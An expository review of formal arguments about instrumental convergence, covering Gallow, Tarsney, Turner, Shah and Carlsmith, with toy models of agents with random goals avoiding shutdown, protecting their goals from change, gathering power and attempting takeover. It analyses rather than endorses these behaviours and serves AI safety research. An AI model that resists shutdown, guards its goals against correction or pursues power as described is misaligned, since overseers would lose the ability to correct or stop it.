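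The lower limit applies to dangerous acts as much as to harmless ones. If seizing power were one of only three things Sia could do, she would do it at least a quarter of the time, which is worrying. But the limit falls quickly as the number of possible acts grows, to about 0.2% with ten acts, so we can learn very little from it about an agent with many options.

### When Sia has later choices to make

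Staying alive and gathering resources are supposed to be useful because of what they let an agent do later. We should therefore look for convergence in sequences of choices, where there is some disagreement about what rationality requires.

A sophisticated chooser works backwards. She predicts what she will do at each later stage and takes this as given when she decides what to do now. A resolute chooser picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a different act later looks better.

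Gallow illustrates the difference with a game in which Sia cares only about paperclips. At the end, she can hand over one paperclip or refuse. A predictor that is never wrong gave her 100 paperclips yesterday if it foresaw that she would hand one over. Before the final choice, she can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning what it predicted.

Suppose Sia is an evidential decision theorist, which means she chooses the act she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. Before she knows the prediction, she would be glad to learn that she hands over the paperclip, because that would mean she has the 100 paperclips. Once she knows the prediction, handing over a paperclip just leaves her with one fewer.

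A sophisticated Sia foresees that she would refuse if she knew, and would then end up with nothing. So she pays the 90, hands over the one, and finishes with 9. A resolute Sia hands over the one as planned without paying the 90, and finishes with 99. Gallow adds that an agent able to bind its future self, as Ulysses did by having his crew tie him to the mast, behaves like a resolute chooser.

The two methods usually agree if nobody is predicting Sia and her desires stay the same. In Gallow's game Take or Wait, she sees a new prize each day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are ten prizes and she must take the last one if she has refused the others. Each plan leads to one prize for certain, so with normally sampled desires, each of the ten plans has a 1/10 probability of being best.

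Only one plan takes the first prize, so a resolute Sia has a 90% probability of waiting on the first day. A sophisticated Sia compares the first prize with the best of the other nine, so her probability of waiting is also 90%. She still prefers the second prize to the first only half the time, as Proposition 3 requires, but waiting is usually better because it leaves nine prizes available. Gallow concludes that, all else equal, Sia is biased towards choices that leave her more choices later.

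### Keeping one's desires

Similar reasoning supports one item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation. Suppose Sia will soon choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, but can first replace her desires with new ones that will make her choose *a*. If she cares only about which prize she gets, changing her desires can't help. Half the time she prefers *a* and will get it either way, and the other half she prefers *b* and would lose it by changing.

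In a grand world, Sia may also care about the change itself, so there are four worlds to consider. She can keep her desires and get *a*, keep them and get *b*, change them and get *a*, or change them and get *b*. A sophisticated Sia knows she won't choose *b* once she has changed, so she ignores the last world. She compares changing and getting *a* with the better of the two worlds where she keeps her desires.

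Gallow says only that Sia is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If the utilities of the three remaining worlds are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each world is equally likely to have the highest utility. Sia keeps her desires in two of the three, so the probability that she keeps them is exactly 2/3.

The bias grows with the number of options Sia would lose by changing her desires. If she had ten prizes to choose from and her new desires would make her choose one particular prize, she would keep her present desires with probability 10/11, or about 91%. With two prizes, if she could commit to taking *b* even after changing, she could bring about any of the four worlds. The bias would then disappear, because she keeps her desires in two of those worlds and changes them in the other two.

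In other decisions, an agent does best by giving up its goal. Gallow imagines a Sia whose only goal is to push the button on her left as often as possible. Pushing it will make her want only to push the button on her right, and pushing that one will switch her goal back. She can't push the left button even once without changing her goal, so she has no reason to protect it.

Gallow found that agents tend to avoid changing their desires, which doesn't imply that they tend to survive. A reader of the draft suggested that an agent that dies has failed to preserve its goal. Gallow replied that such an agent hasn't retained its desires, but hasn't changed them either.

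Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject even this item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The figure of 2/3 assumes that Sia judges a change of desires entirely by her current desires, so anyone who accepts their argument would presumably question that assumption.

### Having more choices and staying alive

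An agent usually has to be alive to make choices, but Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that a bias towards having more choices need not include a bias towards survival. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round that kills her with a probability of 1/6. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again.

Suppose Sia can play up to five rounds of roulette. She has six possible plans, from playing no rounds to playing all five, and five of these plans include the first round. If she is equally likely to choose each plan, as Gallow supposes for the example, she plays the first round with probability 5/6.

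The plans aren't quite equally likely to be best, because playing leaves more to chance than stopping does. If we limit the game to two rounds and sample Sia's desires from a normal distribution, taking the safe option at once is best about 36% of the time. That is slightly more than the one third we get by counting plans, but she still plays more often than not.

The example shows that the two biases can favor different options, but its safe option is odd because it leaves Sia alive with nothing more to decide. Someone who declines to play Russian roulette today can normally still play tomorrow. If the safe option left that possibility open, it would allow more choices than playing would, and Sia would be biased towards it.

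Gallow also doubts that having more options is always valuable. More options take more effort to consider, and an agent with many more options than others may attract resentment and competition. An agent could reasonably see both as drawbacks.

### Do these biases make catastrophe likely?

Gallow considers whether any of the three biases would make Sia likely to exterminate humanity. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to eliminate them could depend heavily on how they responded, and so might leave a great deal to chance. People might also threaten Sia's later choices, but other agents tend to create decisions for her too, so she might face fewer decisions in a future without them.

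The bias towards keeping desires seems more worrying. Gallow accepts that Sia may be unlikely to let people shut her down to change her desires, and that people would remain a threat to those desires. But people might also help her get what she desires, depending on what that is, and other biases could matter more in a complicated real decision.

Human extermination could be very unlikely even if there is a real bias towards it. If you ask Gallow to pick a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he isn't at all likely to pick either.

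Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis has some truth in it but is "mostly false", and that the biases he found don't make catastrophe the default outcome. He says "mostly false" because, for most items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which a random Sia is no more likely to pursue the item than not. That seems insufficient, because Bostrom claimed that the means are useful in a wide range of situations, which can be true despite many exceptions. Without a probability distribution over decisions, Gallow can't tell us how common the exceptions are. Tarsney more fairly describes Gallow's argument as primarily negative, in that it finds a lack of support for convergence on power without claiming to refute it.

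### Single plans and bundles of plans

Gallow's Proposition 3 may seem to contradict what Turner and colleagues found. It seems to imply that, of any two options, each is equally likely to be the better one. But at the fork in the last section, entering the hallway had a 3/4 probability of being better than going to "off" for a very patient robot.

The two results differ in what they count as an option. Turner and colleagues count an action as optimal if at least one optimal policy takes it. Entering the hallway is the first step of three plans, so it is optimal whenever any of them is best. Proposition 3 compares one complete plan with another. Going to "off" beats going to the kitchen half the time, and the same is true for the study and the workshop. But it beats all three only a quarter of the time, so entering the hallway is optimal with probability 3/4.

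In Take or Wait, Gallow reasons about first steps much as Turner does and also finds a bias towards keeping options open. They disagree more about what this bias implies. Turner and colleagues take it as support for the idea that optimal agents tend to seek power and avoid shutdown, while Gallow argues that having more choices later is different from surviving or having power in any ordinary sense.

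### Would random goals reward early control?

In a comment on the draft on the online forum LessWrong, Jeremy Gillen objected that Gallow's models contain nothing like acquiring resources or improving technology. He proposed a model in which Sia acts for a million time steps on a world of 1,000 numbers. She can make small edits to the numbers, or first improve her technology so that she can make larger ones. Her utility function is a random function of the world's whole history. Gillen thought it clear that most such agents would try to gain control early and use it later.

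Gallow replied that he wasn't at all confident about what random desires would favour in this case. If an early act allows more choices later, more plans begin with it, which makes Sia more likely to choose it. But those plans may also be less predictable, which makes her less likely to choose them. He had no idea which effect would be stronger. He was sure only that, as he had proved, a resolute Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two contingency plans.

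Gillen answered that this proof doesn't settle the question. He compared a plan of a million small edits with a plan that improves technology once and then makes 999,999 larger edits. He agreed that random desires favour each plan equally often. But almost all the plans that turn out to be best could still begin by improving technology. He added that we can remove both of Gallow's biases by making the environment deterministic and giving Sia the same number of acts whether or not she improves her technology.

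Gillen is right that Proposition 3 leaves this open, as Take or Wait shows. But his example needs an assumption that Gallow doesn't make. Suppose the utility of each complete history is drawn independently from the same distribution, and every first act leaves the same number of histories available. Each first act is then equally likely to begin the best history, so larger edits give Sia no advantage.

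Gillen proposed drawing the utility function from a Gaussian process, which can give similar histories similar values and so make larger edits worth having. Suppose Sia cares only about where she finishes on a line. She can finish at −1, 0 or 1 without better technology, and at −10, 0 or 10 with it. If nearby points have almost the same value to her and the values of distant points are unrelated, having three choices without the technology is hardly better than having one. With the technology, her three choices differ substantially. One of the two distant points is the best choice for about two thirds of her possible goals, and for the rest she loses almost nothing by having the technology.

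So whether early control is useful depends partly on whether random goals assign similar value to similar histories. Gillen acknowledged that his result depended to some extent on the distribution over desires. Gallow told another reader that he had used the most natural distribution he could think of, and that anyone who objected should say which one to use instead.

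## The case that power is convergent but often cannot be ranked

Tarsney sets out a few conditions that a distribution over goals should meet if it represents total ignorance, and asks what holds under every distribution that meets them. He does this to avoid choosing a particular distribution.

### A decision tree and a family of distributions

Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of everything that could happen. At some points the agent picks the next branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. The tree is finite, and every path ends in one of a fixed set of three or more outcomes. The utility function assigns values only to these final outcomes, unlike the reward functions of Turner and colleagues, which give rewards that add up along the way.

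A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice, which may include tossing a coin. Each strategy produces a lottery over outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility values each position in the tree by the best lottery it can get from there, and takes the branch that offers the best one.

The coffee robot's errand can end in three ways, with coffee on the desk, coffee on the carpet or no coffee. We can draw the lotteries over these outcomes as points in a triangle. At each corner one outcome is certain, and at the centre all three are equally likely. The lotteries that the robot can get from a given position make up some part of the triangle.

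Tarsney counts a utility function as randomly generated if its distribution meets three conditions. First, the distribution is symmetric, so swapping utilities between outcomes gives an equally likely function. For example, a robot that values desk, carpet and no coffee at 1, 0.5 and 0 is as likely as one that values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Second, the distribution is regular, meaning that when utilities are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, every region of possible utility functions with nonzero volume has nonzero probability. Third, it is almost surely non-uniform, meaning there is zero probability that an agent gives every outcome the same utility and so has, in effect, no goal.

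He assumes neither that the utilities are independent nor that they are uniformly distributed. The maximum-entropy assumption meets his conditions, but so does a distribution on which one outcome is nearly always wonderful and the others nearly worthless, which Gallow's conditions exclude. (Gallow in turn allows some worlds' utilities to vary more than others', which symmetry forbids, so neither family contains the other.)

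An instrumental goal, in this framework, is a ranking of positions in a tree. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent, choosing between two positions, is always at least as likely to take the higher-ranked one, and strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to take it. Absolute convergence, as before, requires a probability of 1. Indifferent agents choose at random. These conditions are demanding because each must hold for every distribution in the family, but agents might still follow a strictly convergent ranking only 50.1% of the time.

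### Four ways of having more power

Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries. One range can be wider than another in several senses, and he defines four relations between positions.

| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, with room to move away from it in any direction | Absolute |
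| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, with room to move in any direction | Strict |

To see how inclusion works, suppose the coffee robot can go through one of two doors. The first lets it bring about any of the three outcomes, and the second allows only coffee on the desk or coffee on the carpet. If it likes "no coffee" best, it needs the first door. Otherwise the doors are equally good and it tosses a coin. Leaving aside ties between outcomes, it takes the first door with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. The general proof is similar. The best outcome in the smaller set is never better than the best in the larger set, and for some range of utility functions it is strictly worse. Regularity gives that range a positive probability.

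But half of that 2/3 consists of indifferent robots that chose by coin toss. If the first door carried even a slight risk of a bad result, they would all take the second, and only about a third of robots would still choose the more powerful position.

Interiority is sturdier. Suppose one door leads to an equal chance of each outcome, with nothing left to decide. Behind the other, the robot can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the rest. The lotteries behind this second door form a smaller triangle around the centre point, so the robot can always move some way from the centre towards its favourite outcome. With the utilities of 10, −5 and 0 from earlier, the first door is worth 5/3 and the second is worth

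0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = 5.

Any robot that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes gains something by taking the second door.

The robot will also accept some risk to reach the better position. If trying the second door leads to coffee on the carpet with probability *p*, this robot should still try it as long as 5(1 − *p*) − 5*p* is more than 5/3, which means *p* must be below 1/3. The limit varies with the goal, but in this example it is never lower than 1/6, so every random robot would run a 10% risk of its own worst outcome to reach the better position. This is the best reply to Gallow's charge that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. Tarsney agrees that the proofs are elementary, but they do show that agents will accept some loss to gain power.

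Few real choices satisfy either relation, because gaining one possibility usually means giving up another. Tarsney therefore lets us relabel outcomes before comparing options. He reasons that if we don't know what an agent wants, our measure of its power shouldn't depend on which outcomes it can bring about. Suppose one door leads to coffee on the desk for certain, and the other to a choice between coffee on the carpet and no coffee. Neither set of lotteries contains the other, but if we swap the labels "desk" and "carpet", the second set contains the first. A robot whose favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of the three takes the second door with probability 2/3. The theorems of Turner and colleagues rely on much the same relation.

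Extra lotteries don't always help, however. Tarsney gives an example in which one option leads to these chances:

- desk 1/2, carpet 1/3, no coffee 1/6.

The other option offers a choice between two lotteries:

- desk 1/3, carpet 1/2, no coffee 1/6;
- desk 1/6, carpet 2/3, no coffee 1/6.

If we swap desk and carpet, the first option's only lottery becomes one of the second option's two, so permuted inclusion ranks the second option higher. Yet a robot that prefers desk to carpet takes the first option, a robot with the opposite preference takes the second, and the two preferences are equally likely. The additional lottery only gives more carpet to robots that would have taken the second option without it. Permuted inclusion is therefore only weakly convergent, and "most" in those theorems is roughly as weak.

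Permuted interiority breaks such ties. Suppose one door gives fixed chances of 70% desk, 20% carpet and 10% no coffee. The other starts from 20% desk, 70% carpet and 10% no coffee, but lets the robot move up to ten percentage points from any outcome to any other. Compared with the first door, the second loses half the difference in utility between desk and carpet, but gains a tenth of the difference between the best outcome and the worst. So a robot takes the second door if it prefers carpet to desk, or if it prefers desk by less than a fifth of the difference in utility between its best and worst outcomes. On the maximum-entropy assumption, the latter case adds 1/15 to the original half, so the robot takes the second door about 57% of the time. A robot that cares only about coffee on the desk still takes the first door, because it gets a 70% chance of it there and at most 30% behind the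 second.

Under other distributions, the advantage can be tiny. If the middle outcome is nearly always about halfway between the best and the worst, slight preferences almost never occur and the figure falls to just over 50%. The definitions also cover only choices between two options, so they don't measure how often an option is the best of many.

### Survival, information and resources

Power isn't on Bostrom's list, but Tarsney argues that several items on the list are special cases of power. A destroyed agent can no longer act, so only one lottery remains. If the agent could have had the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival gives it at least the options that death does. Tarsney thinks survival will typically satisfy interiority too, unless the lottery that follows death lies exactly on the boundary of the set of lotteries the living agent could bring about.

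That exception covers the simplest kind of shutdown. If switching the robot off makes "no coffee" certain, the lottery is a corner of the triangle, and no set of lotteries can surround a corner. Suppose the robot can bring about any of the three outcomes while it stays on. It then has a reason to avoid shutdown if it likes either coffee outcome best. If it likes "no coffee" best, which is true of a third of random goals, it is indifferent, and it would accept shutdown if staying on had even a small disadvantage.

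Doing nothing may also differ from being dead. The machine whose goal is to use as little electricity as possible can't match the result of being off by standing idle, because an idle machine still draws current, so inclusion fails here as well.

Information fits the model more neatly. Suppose the robot can carry the coffee down either of two corridors. One has a wet floor on which it will slip and stain the carpet, but it doesn't know which. If it sets off without looking, the coffee has a 50% chance of ending up on the desk and a 50% chance of ending up on the carpet. If it looks first, it can make either result certain. It can also ignore what it sees and get the same 50/50 lottery as before, so looking only adds to its options. I. J. Good proved a closely related theorem in the 1960s, which says that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility.

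*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) briefly reviews the theorem's conditions. One is that the agent's acts don't change the probabilities of the states it is learning about. The theorem can also fail when other people respond to the fact that the agent has learned something. For example, an operator who sees the robot inspecting corridors might become suspicious and switch it off, in which case looking would have had a downside. Gallow's game with the predictor, in which Sia pays to stay ignorant, is another exception.

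Money, energy and computing power can give an agent a better chance of success at whatever it tries. A bigger battery might let the robot raise the probability of any outcome it likes from 50% to 60%, and every random robot would then want the battery. Tarsney concedes that this connection is more tenuous, because a resource rarely helps with every end. If the robot can already ensure that there is no coffee by standing still, a battery doesn't help with that. The battery still gives the robot more lotteries to choose from, but it no longer raises the probability of every outcome, so convergence is strict rather than absolute.

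He doesn't think these idealisations make the results worthless. Economists learn from models of infinitely repeated games even though nobody plays a game forever, and Good's theorem is informative even though gathering information always uses some resources.

### A choice that no ranking can predict

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. A measure that gave each position a number would be more useful, because we could then say which of any two positions a random agent was more likely to choose. Tarsney's Proposition 5 is that no such measure exists, given only his three conditions.

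His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. With three outcomes, we can call them a veto and a boost. The veto lets the robot rule out one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The boost lets it pick one outcome and raise its probability to 3/5, leaving the others with 1/5 each.

Suppose the robot cares only about keeping the carpet clean. Coffee on the carpet is worth 0, and the other two outcomes are worth 1 each. If it vetoes the carpet, it is sure to get 1. If it takes the boost, it can expect at most 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, so it prefers the veto.

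Now suppose it cares only about getting coffee onto the desk, so that outcome is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The veto gives it a 1/2 chance of success and the boost gives it a 3/5 chance, so it prefers the boost.

Tarsney calls the first kind of agent easy to please. It finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible and wants protection from a few bad ones. A hard-to-please agent finds most outcomes nearly as bad as possible and wants to make the few good ones more likely. Either pattern can hold even if we know nothing about which outcomes are good. Suppose 99% of agents are easy to please, with each outcome equally likely to be the bad one, and the remaining 1% are spread over every other possible utility function. This distribution meets all three conditions, and at least 99% of random agents choose the veto, whereas at least 99% choose the boost if 99% are hard to please instead.

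A complete ranking has to place the veto above the boost, below it or level with it, and each placement is wrong under at least one of these two distributions. Ranking them level would be right only if agents were equally likely to choose either under every distribution.

Tarsney considers one natural measure of power, which is the highest probability the agent can give an event, averaged over all events. An event is any set of outcomes, such as "some coffee arrives". If we leave out events that are certain or impossible, an agent with the veto can give any single outcome a probability of up to 1/2 and any pair of outcomes a probability of 1, for an average of 0.75. With the boost, these maximums are 3/5 and 4/5, for an average of 0.7. So the veto confers more power by this measure, although a population of hard-to-please agents would almost always turn it down.

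If the worst outcome is worth 0, the best 1 and the middle one *m*, then the veto is worth (1 + *m*)/2 and the boost (3 + *m*)/5, so the veto is better whenever *m* is above 1/3. On the maximum-entropy assumption, *m* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so two thirds of random agents choose the veto. This assumption gives a prediction only because it adds information about how utilities are distributed. The POWER measure of Turner and colleagues can rank every state for the same reason.

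Other features of an agent's utilities matter besides how easy it is to please. An agent whose utilities cluster tightly, with a few outliers, wants control over the outliers. If half the outcomes are nearly perfect for an agent and half are nearly worthless, it mainly wants an outcome from the better half and cares little which one. Tarsney concludes that any concept of power we derive without knowing how the agents got their goals will either leave some situations unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.

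Proposition 5 doesn't establish how often unrankable choices come up. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive advanced AI, treat the force of convergence arguments as "under investigation" and suggest assuming more about the agent's environment. They imagine people constantly destroying and replacing AI systems and taking their labour. In Tarsney's terms, such treatment would shrink the set of lotteries available to an agent that doesn't seek power, so the alternatives would be more likely to outrank not seeking power.

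### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks the problem matters less for agents that could become extremely powerful. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery in the triangle, so no other set of lotteries could give any agent a better option.

Absolute power is probably unattainable, but an agent with nearly absolute power can do nearly as well, because expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change. Suppose the robot could give any outcome a probability of 98%, leaving 1% for each of the others. This is better than the boost for every goal, and better than the veto unless *m* is above 48/49. On the maximum-entropy assumption, about 98% of agents therefore prefer it to the veto. A population of extremely easy-to-please agents would still choose the veto, so Proposition 5 strictly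 still applies to near-absolute power. But those agents would lose at most 0.01 in expected utility by taking near-absolute power instead.

An agent will rarely be handed such power, and an attempt to seize it could fail. Tarsney says the most interesting thing to calculate would be how often random agents seek power when success is doubtful and failure would be bad for them, but that we lack well-motivated assumptions for doing so. A toy example can still show how the answer depends on the chance of success. Suppose the robot can either accept an equal chance of each outcome or make an attempt that gives it absolute power if it succeeds and its worst outcome if it fails. Accepting is worth (1 + *m*)/3, and the attempt is worth its probability of success. On the maximum-entropy assumption, the share of robots that make the attempt rises from zero when its chance of success is one in three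 or less to 100% when it is two in three or more. The share is 20% at a 40% chance of success, 50% at 50%, and 80% at 60%.

Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, reaches a similar view by comparing an AI's best way of "going rogue" with its best alternative. If a superintelligent AI could take over the world very easily and by many different routes, it could probably find a route it had no objection to, with little need to worry about failure. It would then only have to prefer having taken over to its best alternative, which is a very weak form of convergence. Otherwise, its choice also depends on how likely it is to succeed, how much it minds failing, what it would have to do along the way, and how satisfied it would be if it didn't try. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that one system could gain such an advantage, especially if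 AI capabilities advance very quickly, but he expects other capable AIs to exist by then and thinks their work could help prevent it.

Tarsney draws the same contrast. In a world of many rivals, even the most powerful individuals can't hope for near-absolute power. Pursuing it is also risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. We may then be able to infer little from convergence about what agents will do, and even less about whether they would seek power to the catastrophic degree that Thorstad asks about.

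Tarsney also remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That seems right, but an agent with a random goal would also pick each of two evenly matched options half the time, so a 50% chance could arise without any tendency to seek power.

### Does power for one agent mean less for others?

Under these definitions, an agent can gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them asked for something different, the rest would defer. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. He expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way, but he leaves it to others to work out when this happens.

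In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos had earlier adapted the POWER measure to games with several players by asking how well each could do on average if the others kept their present strategies. He considered the extreme case in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is another's loss. The players' POWER then adds up to at least that total, and equals it only when everyone is already playing as well as possible against the others.

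If a win at chess scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the POWER of two beginners playing each other adds up to about 2, because perfect play would easily beat the moves either of them actually makes. As they improve, each leaves the other fewer mistakes to exploit, and the sum falls towards 0. Stavrianos suggests that power becomes scarcer as agents become more capable. But the proof applies only to players whose interests are completely opposed, and an agent with a randomly drawn goal would usually agree with people about some outcomes and disagree about others.

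### Agents that dislike seeking power

The model also leaves out any feelings an agent has about its own actions. An agent might be so averse to seeking power that it refuses to do so even when power would get it a better outcome. Tarsney accepts that no ranking could then be absolutely convergent. But he argues that if we know nothing about the agent, an attraction to power-seeking is as likely as an aversion, so weak and strict convergence could still hold.

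Suppose interiority holds, so every agent would choose the more powerful of two positions if it considered only the outcomes. If half of the agents also have preferences for or against seeking power itself that are strong enough to determine their choice, and these preferences are evenly divided, then 75% of all agents still choose power. As such preferences become stronger and more common, the share choosing power gets closer to 50%.

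## Whether goals concern states, outcomes or whole histories

Tarsney's utility functions cover only final outcomes, Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, and Gallow gives Sia desires about complete histories of the world. "All possible utility functions" therefore refers to a different set in each case. An agent that cares about whole histories can object to anything along the way, even a single key press, while one that cares only about the final outcome can't object to how it is reached. As a result, a strong bias against shutdown under one of these sets can disappear under another.

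### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah criticised a common argument for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. The argument starts with Omohundro's point that inconsistent agents, like the traveller who pays to go round in circles, lose out by their own standards, so we should expect a superintelligent agent to maximise expected utility. It ends with the claim that such an agent will seek resources and resist shutdown.

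Shah rejected the last step. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that awards one point for each action the robot would take given the history so far, and none for any other action. We can construct such a function for any behaviour, so we learn nothing about a system from knowing that it maximises some utility function over histories. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, reduces his argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

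One reader pointed out that the recipe needs a small fix. Suppose a robot's habit, in an episode of ten steps, is to twitch twice and then switch itself off, which earns three points. Suppose also that if it twitches at the third step instead, its habit from then on is to twitch until the end. Twitching at the third step then loses one point but earns seven more, for a total of nine. So a utility function meant to describe a robot that switches itself off gives the robot a reason to stay on. Withholding all later points once the robot departs from its habit fixes this. Shah agreed, and said he had been assuming that episodes never end.

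If preferences can be over whole histories, a traveller who goes round in circles also need not be irrational, since the traveller might like round trips. Katja Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, points out that people often pay airlines to bring them back to where they started and don't feel cheated.

One objection to Shah is that coherence arguments do have content once we name a resource that the agent doesn't value for its own sake, because wasting that resource is then a mistake, whatever else the agent wants. This seems right, and limited resources are common. But it doesn't help with random goals, because a randomly drawn utility function almost never leaves the agent indifferent to the resource itself. The theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares doesn't help with random goals for the same reason.

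Shah thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems rather than ones that twitch, but that we need facts about the people or the training to reach that conclusion. Like Gallow's Proposition 2, his construction doesn't show how common the goals in question are.

### One corridor, three ways of counting

Suppose a robot with a camera stands in the middle of a corridor. It first chooses whether to shut down or continue. At each of the next three steps, it presses a left key or a right key. If it continued, each press moves it one metre in that direction. If it shut down, the keys do nothing and the camera shows the same blank picture until the end.

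Suppose the robot's goal concerns only the last picture. After three moves the robot can be one or three metres from the middle, on either side, so continuing leads to four possible endings and shutdown leads to one. If we draw a utility for each ending independently from the same continuous distribution, shutdown is best with probability 1/5.

If the goal concerns the whole sequence of pictures, the eight ways of pressing the keys give eight walks, and shutdown still gives a single blank sequence, so the probability falls to 1/9. If the goal also includes which keys the robot pressed, shutdown gives eight histories too, because the robot can press the dead keys in eight ways.

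| What the goal covers | Histories after shutdown | Histories after continuing | Chance that shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last picture | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
| All pictures | 1 | 8 | 1/9 |
| All pictures and key presses | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

With twenty steps instead of three, the three chances would be 1/22, about one in a million, and still 1/2.

The last row depends on the questionable assumption that a robot can still press keys after it has shut down. If shutdown ends the key presses, it leaves only one history, and the chance is 1/9 again. The "game over" screen in Pac-Man raised a similar problem.

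The last row also assumes that two histories with the same pictures but different key presses are as unrelated in value as any other two. We can relax this by letting a history's utility be a random number for its pictures plus a weight times another random number for its key presses, both uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then best 11% of the time with a weight of zero, about 15% with a weight of 0.1, and about 32% with a weight of 1. It approaches 50% only when the weight is very large. Most of the bias against shutdown therefore remains when the robot's utility depends only a little on its own key presses.

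### The exact conditions

Turner originally expected the power-seeking theorems to be hard to extend beyond Markov decision processes. He then realised that the same counting argument works for any agent that assigns each outcome a utility and maximises expected utility over a finite set of lotteries.

Turner first applied this to utility functions over observation histories. An observation history is the complete sequence of what the agent observes up to some fixed final step. In his example, the agent watches an image of 100 by 100 black or white pixels for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees. If it flips the second pixel instead, it has 49 flips left, each of which can be any of the 10,000 pixels, so there are 10¹⁹⁶ possible histories. If the values of any utility function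 over these histories are permuted in every possible way, at most about one in 10¹⁹⁶ of the resulting functions strictly favours dying.

As in the earlier theorems, the options after survival must include relabelled copies of the options after death, and the strength of the bias depends on the number of copies. In a deterministic environment, this condition always holds when survival leaves more histories open than death does, because each plan leads to exactly one history and we can swap any two histories.

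Randomness can prevent the theorem from applying. A reader gave an example in which flipping one pixel also turns on an orange or purple light at random, while flipping the other turns on a red, green or blue light at random. One action then always leads to a lottery over two equally likely histories and the other to a lottery over three, so no relabelling can turn one into the other. Turner agreed that the theorem doesn't apply here. A bias towards survival could still exist in such a case, but it would need a different proof.

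Turner then considered utility functions over action-observation histories, which record what the agent does as well as what it sees. For any two first actions, equal numbers of permuted versions of a utility function strictly favour each one over the other. The proof swaps all the histories that follow one action with all those that follow the other, so every utility function that favours one action has a partner that favours the other. This requires a deterministic environment in which the agent always has the same number of actions, even when it is dead, and no further restrictions on the utility function. He concluded that optimal behaviour for such goals would usually look like random twitching. He doubted that adding randomness to the environment would restore any interesting convergence, but didn't work out that case.

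Reward functions over states come in between. In a version of the example with only four pixels, an agent that survives can still reach more than 10²⁹ observation histories but at most 16 final images. Only the final image matters to an agent that maximises its average reward, so its bias against dying is no stronger than 16 to 1. Turner suggested that a very capable planner with a random utility function over observation histories could be far more dangerous than one with a random reward function. According to Thorstad, most later power-seeking theorems build on the 2021 model, so they concern this moderate case.

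The distinction between these kinds of goals can easily blur. Turner points out that if each observation includes the agent's previous action, observation histories record everything that action-observation histories do. Much the same happens if the agent sees the complete state of a world with reversible dynamics, since every sequence of actions then leads to a different state. So saying that an agent cares about "the state of the world" isn't enough to identify which kind of goal it has. Shah doubted that assuming agents care about states would rescue the argument for convergence unless the states were very coarse and included only the features that people care about.

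Tarsney's results also depend on how finely we describe outcomes. If each outcome included the route the agent took to reach it, no two options could lead to the same outcome, so no option could offer every lottery that another offers. This would rule out both inclusion and interiority. We could still compare options by relabelling outcomes, but in the last row of the table each option is a relabelled copy of the other, so neither gives the robot more power.

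### Chess with random scores

A commenter on Turner's result compared it to an experiment with computer chess. A chess program usually looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and assumes each player will choose the best move for their own side. Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the scores with random numbers. The program played at random when it looked only one move ahead, but it played much better as it looked further ahead, even though the scores contained no information about chess.

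The commenter compared looking one move ahead to having a goal about action histories, because neither gives the agent an overall tendency to prefer one move over another. They compared looking two moves ahead to having a reward function over states, and thought it would produce a mild preference for moves that allow more replies. They compared looking as far ahead as possible to having a goal about observation histories.

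That last point is backwards, because in chess the opponent chooses the reply. Levene and Fenner's *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* reports that a program looking two moves ahead with random scores favours moves that leave its opponent fewer replies. Suppose one move allows a single reply and another allows three. The opponent will pick the reply with the lowest score for the program. The move with three replies is therefore better only if the single reply has the lowest of the four random scores, which has a probability of 1/4. So the program makes the more restrictive move three quarters of the time.

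Levene and Fenner also prove a more general result for a program that looks further ahead. If, at every later turn, one move gives the opponent no more choices than another and gives the program no fewer, the program is at least as likely to choose the former as the latter, and strictly more likely if any of these numbers differ. The proof assumes that all positions at the same depth after a given move allow the same number of moves. If every position in the game allowed the same number of moves, each first move would be equally likely to come out best, as shutting down and continuing are in the last row of the table.

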